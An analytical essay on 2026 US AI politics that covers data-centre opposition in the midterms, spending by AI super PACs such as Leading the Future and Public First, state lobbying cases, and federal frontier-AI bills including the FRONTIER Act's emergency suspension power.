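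The August poll is the most systematic evidence that data centres helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Part of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but opposition was still linked to vote choice after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics.

This doesn't establish that opposition to data centres changed anyone's vote. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so some people may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's opinion. The exit poll has a different weakness because voters could call an issue important without giving up any other, so a majority could call several issues "major".

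Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting only on data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures. But these votes were about construction, so they don't show whether voters support pre-deployment testing.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and a swing that large must have had causes besides AI. AI probably added to the Democrats' margin in places where data centres were an issue, such as Texas and Ohio, but estimating the effect convincingly would require comparing similar districts with and without data centres.

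The election may still affect legislation if politicians merely believe that AI cost their colleagues seats. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit.

### What the campaign money bought

Much of the money in AI politics goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI networks had backers from rival developers:

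| Group | Aim | Main backers | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
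| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Make the AI industry's support a liability | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | About $5 million by mid-October | All 10 targets defeated |

The spending figures for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit. Gage's count, based on federal filings up to 6 November, is much lower, at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for all the groups that want stricter rules. The gap is probably partly due to federal filings leaving out state races, such as Florida's election for governor, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. By both counts, supporters of stricter rules outspent their opponents.

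That holds only for groups devoted to AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. These donors have many other interests, so not all of their money should be counted as spending on AI policy, but politicians who hope for some of it have a reason to listen to them about AI.

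Leading the Future's 85% success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, also backed many candidates in safe seats. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Using federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October.

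By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all three. One was a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. The Democrat there called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Public First's record is also hard to attribute to its spending. The Democrats it backed in prominent races won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, so the national swing explains its results about as well as its spending does. The swing could also explain the record of the two smaller groups. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but that count includes Ohio Senator Jon Husted twice because he was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans.

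The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where the two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written the state's frontier AI law. Public First, which backed Bores, outspent Leading the Future, but he lost. Leading the Future still didn't gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

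The group also had trouble with a donor and some of the candidates it backed. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million because OpenAI's staff objected. Byron Donalds, whom the group had helped in Florida's election for governor, endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill to require shutdown controls for advanced AI.

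These failures are evidence that AI companies can't simply buy the policy they want. They are weaker evidence that the money had no effect, because a minority of senators can block legislation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as a Leading the Future spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators could be enough to stop one.

### What the companies want

AI companies disagree about regulation, and some support binding rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, by Gage's count. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

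Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety groups both already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Outside auditing would allow more testing and checking than a small government centre can do.

This support may be both sincere and self-interested. A careful developer loses less to its rivals if the law requires them to be careful too. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies from new competitors. That worry is reasonable for rules with high fixed costs, but less so for the state frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

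The companies' sincerity is easier to judge when a rule would hurt their business. Disclosure rules place little burden on a large developer that already publishes most of the information. Government power to stop a release could do a developer serious harm, and Anthropic accepted such a power in principle even after the export directive took its own models off the market.

Safety groups want more than the companies have agreed to. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to demand mandatory safety standards set by the government instead of by developers. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They also wanted Congress to let states go further than the federal rules, their biggest difference with the technology industry's trade groups.

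### Whether lobbying changes the law

The evidence that lobbying changes AI laws comes mostly from individual cases. One of the clearest is a Utah bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

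The letter may well have killed the bill, since Republicans controlled the state Senate and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. But the order of events doesn't prove it. Legislatures drop many bills without any letter from the White House, and some senators may have already opposed this one. Voters didn't punish the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

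In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A group can win changes to a bill's text and still lose the final decision, so the signing alone doesn't show that lobbying failed. The only frontier safety measure in Connecticut's new legislation was whistleblower protection.

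A correlation between lobbying and legal text would be hard to interpret even with hundreds of cases. Companies lobby hardest on bills that seem likely to pass, so lobbying could look useless or even seem to help a bill pass. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, which could make money look more persuasive than it is. Legislators also sometimes remove a duty because the objection to it is correct.

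A useful study would trace wording from a company's request to an amendment, then compare similar bills on which nobody made that request. The outside audit requirement would be a good place to start, because Illinois enacted it after California and New York had dropped it. Researchers would need to know what the companies asked for in each state, but American lobbying reports usually give only the amount a company spent and the bills it discussed, not the wording it wanted.

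Industry estimates deserve similar caution. The CCIA's chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

### The federal bills

The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 removed a moratorium that offered no federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. The main proposals of 2026 all include such duties, but differ in how much state law they would override:

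| Proposal | Main duties for frontier developers | Effect on state law | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Safety framework, risk disclosure, audit every six months | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties; government can suspend a dangerous model | Blocks new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced, no floor vote |
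| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Adds wider incident reporting and audits of AI that builds AI | Overrides only weaker laws | Outline published, full text unreleased |
| Senate negotiators' plan, September | Reasonable precautions against harm | Blocks enforcement of laws on certain model risks | No agreement before the election recess |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page June draft. It used the revenue threshold and most of the definition of catastrophic risk from the state laws, but was tougher than any of them on audits and fines. Developers would have needed an outside audit every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would have received $300 million over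 three years, which would have raised its yearly funding to about ten times its current appropriation.

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop models, though not how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

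Brad Carson, who leads ARI and co-founded Public First, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The federal duties looked strong enough to make up for most of what the states would lose on catastrophic risk. But for three years states could not have responded to a new danger, and the federal transparency and audit duties would then have expired unless Congress renewed them.

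The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft up. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The FRONTIER Act's most important addition is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

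No state frontier law gives officials such a power. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If it became law, officials would find it harder to repeat the export directive against Anthropic without giving reasons, although they might still use export controls by citing some other danger.

Trahan changed the pre-emption clause after the election. Under the outline she released on 19 November, the federal law would not override state laws that protect people more. A seven-day federal deadline for reporting incidents, for example, would override California's usual 15-day deadline but not the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. Other comparisons would be harder, because a state law can be stricter than the federal one on some duties and weaker on others, and courts would need to know whether to compare whole laws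 or individual duties.

The revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Doing so would probably win over some Democrats but could lose Republicans whose votes the bill needs in the Senate.

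In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the bill as proposed. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate was no further along in September, when John Thune, the Republican leader, was discussing a "duty of care" with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products. The negotiators had apparently not agreed on a definition of "reasonable", which would largely determine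 how strict the law was.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the midterms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The bill had little chance in a Republican Senate because none of its announced sponsors was a Republican. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

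### The next Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, one that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill because of the Republicans' defeat.

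That forecast seems too confident about the president. In September Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said that existing powers were enough. Overriding his veto of a bill would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

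Democrats also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, report that some want to start with the disclosure rules that states already have, others want independent audits, and some progressives favour moratoriums. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal safety standards and independent audits before release. Her plan is closer to the safety groups' demands than to existing state laws.

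Democrats can investigate companies without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request is not binding, but the same politicians will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

The EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement, hoping that the election has weakened Trump's resistance, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to work with the new Congress but expects it to take time. Congress can pass domestic rules that resemble Europe's, but it can't negotiate an international agreement on the president's behalf.
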